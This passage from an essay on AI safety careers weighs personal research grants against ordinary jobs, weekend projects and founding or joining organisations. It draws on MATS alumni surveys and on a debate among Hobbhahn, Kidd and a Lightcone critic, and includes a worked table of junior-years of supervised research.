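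Becoming a good research manager might let the engineer help other newcomers more than any independent project would, because it would free leads to supervise more juniors. But the engineer may not be able to get such a job. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience described how hard it was to move into AI safety. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A software engineer with four years' experience and no management record would probably find it harder.

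The best alternative to a personal grant may be an ordinary job. It costs safety funders nothing, and it pays the engineer while safety teams' hiring plans change. It can also be better training. One MATS alumnus thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, because the technical problems there were harder. MATS expects some alumni to build skills in industry before returning to alignment.

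The engineer could also do a small research project at weekends. For the price of one six-month stipend, a funder could give ten people $6,000 each, then offer full-time grants to those who did best. Progress would be slower, and people with children might have no weekends to spare. But for someone with a job, the third premise holds only if a full-time grant is better than keeping the job and doing research at weekends, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

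Hobbhahn warned that people who can't find a place in AI safety might, for lack of an alternative, join AI companies' capability teams, which work to make AI systems more powerful. If so, a personal grant could be worthwhile even if the research achieved little, because it would keep someone out of capability work.

Few fellowship graduates seem to work on AI capabilities. Only one of the 72 people in the 2024 MATS survey reported doing so. MATS later listed three alumni of the surveyed programmes who had chosen that category, but one was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The other two were on Anthropic's team that trains base models. Clay estimated that about 30 people in the larger dataset, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

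If the same 4.5% of grant recipients would otherwise have taken capabilities jobs, a funder would have to support about 22 people, at a cost of more than $2.5 million a year, to keep one person from taking such a job. The true rate could be higher, since many of the fellows had found safety jobs and people who went into capabilities may be less likely to answer a MATS survey. Neither source covers people who never got into a fellowship.

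### Whether to found an organisation or join one

The engineer is unlikely to found an organisation alone, but could work for one that somebody else founded. People in the field have disagreed about whether experienced people should found organisations since at least 2023, when a reader told Hobbhahn that most potential founders would achieve more as managers in existing ones.

Kidd argued for more founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), and wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold within eight years. At the 25% annual growth Kidd cited, it would grow only about sixfold. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and a hundredfold 78%. Kidd thought ordinary hiring could not achieve this and that the field's customs discouraged people from starting anything. Researchers and prolific writers had higher status than founders, and often better pay and access to advice.

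The critic from Lightcone also wanted more organisations, but thought Kidd had the argument backwards. In the critic's view, someone who only wants the field to grow should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can take on a lot of people, and a new organisation is worth starting when its founder understands the problem unusually well. A bad product eventually loses its customers, but a nonprofit can keep raising money for useless work, so its founders have to notice their own mistakes. The critic expected that encouraging inexperienced founders would mostly produce companies selling vaguely safety-related training tasks to AI developers.

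Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Kidd also did not think a great founder would do more for the field's growth at one of the critic's examples. Neither side offered figures on how many research places founders and managers had created. Another participant argued that a founder is most useful when everyone else is neglecting a problem, which is a reason for founding that depends less on growth. Someone who wants to do standard interpretability research can join an existing company, but in 2023 someone who wanted to apply singular learning theory to alignment had no obvious place to do it.

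Potential founders may also need little money to try. EA Funds argues that the number of people who try depends partly on how much they must risk, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. According to MATS, about 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. So founders are a minority even among people with excellent training and contacts, but they are not extremely rare.

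Hobbhahn thought that the opportunity costs of new organisations were minimal even if more than half of them failed, because most of their staff could not otherwise have worked on AI safety and could look for another job if the organisation closed. This argument is convincing for junior staff, but for founders it depends on what they would have done instead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a potential founder could manage four juniors at an existing organisation for three years, providing 12 junior-years of supervised research. If the founder starts an organisation instead, they spend the first half-year raising money and hiring, and then four juniors join. If the organisation fails after a year, the founder spends half a year finding a management job and supervises four juniors there. If it succeeds, it has eight juniors in the second year and 12 in the third, with one more lead for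 every four additional juniors.

| What the founder does | Junior-years over three years |
|---|---|
| Manages in an existing organisation | 12 |
| Starts an organisation that fails | 8 |
| Starts one that succeeds and finds its extra leads outside the field | 22 |
| Starts one that succeeds and hires its extra leads from existing teams | 22, less 12 lost elsewhere |

If the extra leads come from outside the field, founding an organisation is the better choice when its chance of success is above 29%. Hobbhahn could therefore be right that new organisations are worth funding even if more than half will fail. But if the extra leads come from existing teams where each supervised four juniors, even a successful organisation leaves the field with a net 10 junior-years, fewer than if the founder had taken the management job.

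Hobbhahn also responded to this, arguing that many capable mentors were in comfortable jobs at AI companies where they did little mentoring. If each of the extra leads had previously supervised only one junior, existing teams would lose 3 junior-years instead of 12, and the net total would be 19. The loss is smaller still if no existing team would have let the founder manage anyone, since even an organisation that fails after a year supports some research that would not otherwise have happened.

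The trade-offs have also changed since 2023, because money is now much easier to find but experienced researchers are not. Resolution says the shortage of people for founding teams is one of the things keeping funders from spending more, and admits that it may be making the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. It has asked for ideas for creating positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, and its grant includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere.
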